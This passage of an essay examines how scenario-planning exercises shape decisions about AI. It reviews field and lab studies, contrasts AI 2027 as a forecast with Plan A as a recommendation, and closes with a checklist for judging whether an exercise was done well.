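The most useful evidence comes from people making recommendations about real projects. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies with experts including company owners, freight executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, the experts recommended for or against investments such as roads, rail lines and ports, and said how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after spending a morning on one, and a third time after hearing about all three or four.

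The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a scenario, within groups of people from similar organisations. At an ocean port, 71 per cent of the experts' judgements had changed by lunchtime. Of the changed judgements, 47 per cent had become more favourable to the investment. That share was 63 per cent for investments that looked useful in the expert's own scenario and 31 per cent for those that looked wasteful.

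The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, not what it should do if the scenario came true. The experts' advice about the real future therefore depended partly on which room they had spent the morning in. Some of them may have learned something, since a scenario can remind people of a real advantage of a railway, but people in different rooms drew different lessons.

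This is a serious problem for an "if AGI arrived" question, which usually has only one scenario. After a morning discussing the £2 agent, the trustees will probably be too keen on whatever suits that scenario. Firm opinions offer some protection, whether or not they are right. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, and their accuracy made no difference.

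Seeing all the scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence, which averaged 81 per cent before and after, but it did make them more flexible. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices going to the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

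These workshops had no control group, and the experts weren't accountable for how the investments turned out. They also used the scenarios only once, and nobody measured how long the changes lasted.

### A session is not a crisis

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to measuring what people do by using a business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to it. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had worked very well, so it may help successful organisations least, even though they may need it most. In another controlled experiment, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) adapted a common scenario method so that people considered more surprising and extreme outcomes.

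None of these experiments followed an organisation into a crisis. The researchers measured confidence, the width of ranges, recommendations and moves in a game, much as the premortem studies did. In a crisis, people also need money, staff and working telephones, and they may have forgotten the exercise. One field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* similarly criticises the many published success stories for rarely explaining when scenario planning fails.

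### *AI 2027* as a prediction

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, shows how hard it is to separate a story from a forecast. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. During 2027, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

The group said it was highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". It warned that its forecast was much less well grounded after 2026, and thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it described. But it also called the progress it described "roughly our median guess". *AI 2027* was partly a forecast, unlike the charity's scenario, so people had some reason to read it as one.

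Readers couldn't easily tell which parts of the story the group thought likely. In the story, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best AI in February 2027 by copying it in 25 fragments from 25 servers. Readers can't infer how likely this theft is from the group's median guess about the pace of progress, yet the story describes the theft in more technical detail than most of the events around it.

Critics mostly attacked the forecast. The blogger titotal argued in June 2025 that the model behind the dates assumed ever-faster growth without good evidence, and that it gave early dates from almost any starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology challenges the story's pace more broadly.

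The group's forecasts then moved later and back again. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo did not expect the automated coder until late 2029, but during the year the group's forecasts moved back towards 2027. A company that planned from these dates would have hurried its preparations, slowed them and hurried them again within about 18 months. If it had instead used the story to ask whether spies could copy its AI, it would have had the same security gap to close throughout.

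By late 2026, *AI 2027* looked better than many of its critics had expected. In the story, AI can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. This is close to METR's October estimate for Anthropic, though the story's figure leaves out gains from extra computing power. The story's boldest claims concern 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet. A correct forecast about coding also would not make the theft more likely.

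### *Plan A* as a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *Plan A*, and was clearer about how readers should use it. *Plan A* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

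Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to *Plan A*, calls the latter a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. If 2029 passes without an agreement, that won't show that the group's forecasting was poor.

*Plan A* still contains predictions. The group says the effects it describes are what it would expect if governments adopted the plan, and it predicts that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. The website's summary calls the work "a detailed forecast and recommendation", so a hurried reader could still be confused.

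It helps to sort the claims before arguing about them, because some can be tested without deciding whether the treaty is desirable or likely. For example, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. If the governments could find only 90 per cent, they would probably have less time to make AI safe before somebody cheated successfully.

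The detail in *Plan A* makes it easier to criticise, but may also make success seem more likely than it is. A believable story in which a treaty works shows that the treaty could work, but its chance of working depends on every necessary step succeeding.

### One scenario crowds out the others

In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., which gave it more than 3,500 shops. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that UPS's managers had considered four scenarios, and that one, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World", convinced them to invest in shops. Scenarios are meant to influence decisions, and the purchase may well have been sensible. But when one scenario out of four is so persuasive, managers should check how the investment would do in the other three.

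An organisation with only one scenario should write a contrary one before it spends much money. In the charity's contrary scenario, the £2 agent might work well for six months, but then the tribunal refuses appeals written by AI and the supplier goes out of business. The charity would then wish it had kept its caseworkers and signed a shorter contract. A different person should write this scenario, and the group should give it as much time and detail as the first so that they don't reject it just because it is duller.

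### The decision has already been made

Suppose the charity's director has privately promised to buy the agent. The director writes a condition in which early buyers do well, the staff conclude that they need the agent, and the trustees receive what looks like independent advice from twelve people.

Leaders can also use an exercise to avoid a decision by asking for another scenario whenever somebody wants an answer. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, which compares a successful exercise with an unsuccessful one, identifies three habits that keep organisations stuck: defending a failing strategy, putting off a difficult choice and passing responsibility to someone else. Interviewing participants beforehand can help show whether the organisation is ready to act on what it finds.

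Before the session, the charity can ask the director to write down what they intend to do and what finding would change their mind. A trustee keeps the note, and someone else writes the "if" part of the scenario question. If no finding would change the director's mind, the staff can skip the exercise and the director can defend the purchase openly.

### Preparation that brings the danger closer

A government that imagines a rival's secret AGI project may start its own, giving the rival a reason to do the same. If both governments run exercises like RAND's *Two Moonshots* game, in which some players wanted aggressive action, each may see the other's precautions as proof that its suspicions were right.

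The charity could do the same on a small scale. If it stops training caseworkers because it expects AI to write appeals, within a few years it may have to use AI even if the AI isn't good enough. Before approving a costly preparation, the group can ask one member to play an outsider, such as a rival, a funder or a job applicant, and say how they would respond on noticing it. Training a second person to check appeals passes this test easily because it makes the charity less dependent on AI.

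Preparation can also prevent the feared outcome, which makes the original scenario look foolish. If two governments slow AI development because of a frightening scenario, its dates will turn out wrong. A scenario's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the exercise's value.

### How to judge an exercise

Someone who wasn't in the room can judge most of this from the records. In a good exercise:

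- The participants wrote down their probabilities before the session, and anyone who later changed theirs named a new fact.
- The condition was specific enough that everyone pictured roughly the same thing.
- The notes separate what happens in the scenario from what people expect to happen.
- The group gave a contrary scenario equal time before spending much money.
- The leader recorded in advance what they intended to do and what would change their mind.
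- Somebody asked how outsiders would react to each costly preparation.
- The group changed a plan, or produced evidence that the plan already worked.
- Each gap the group chose to close has an owner, a deadline and a test.
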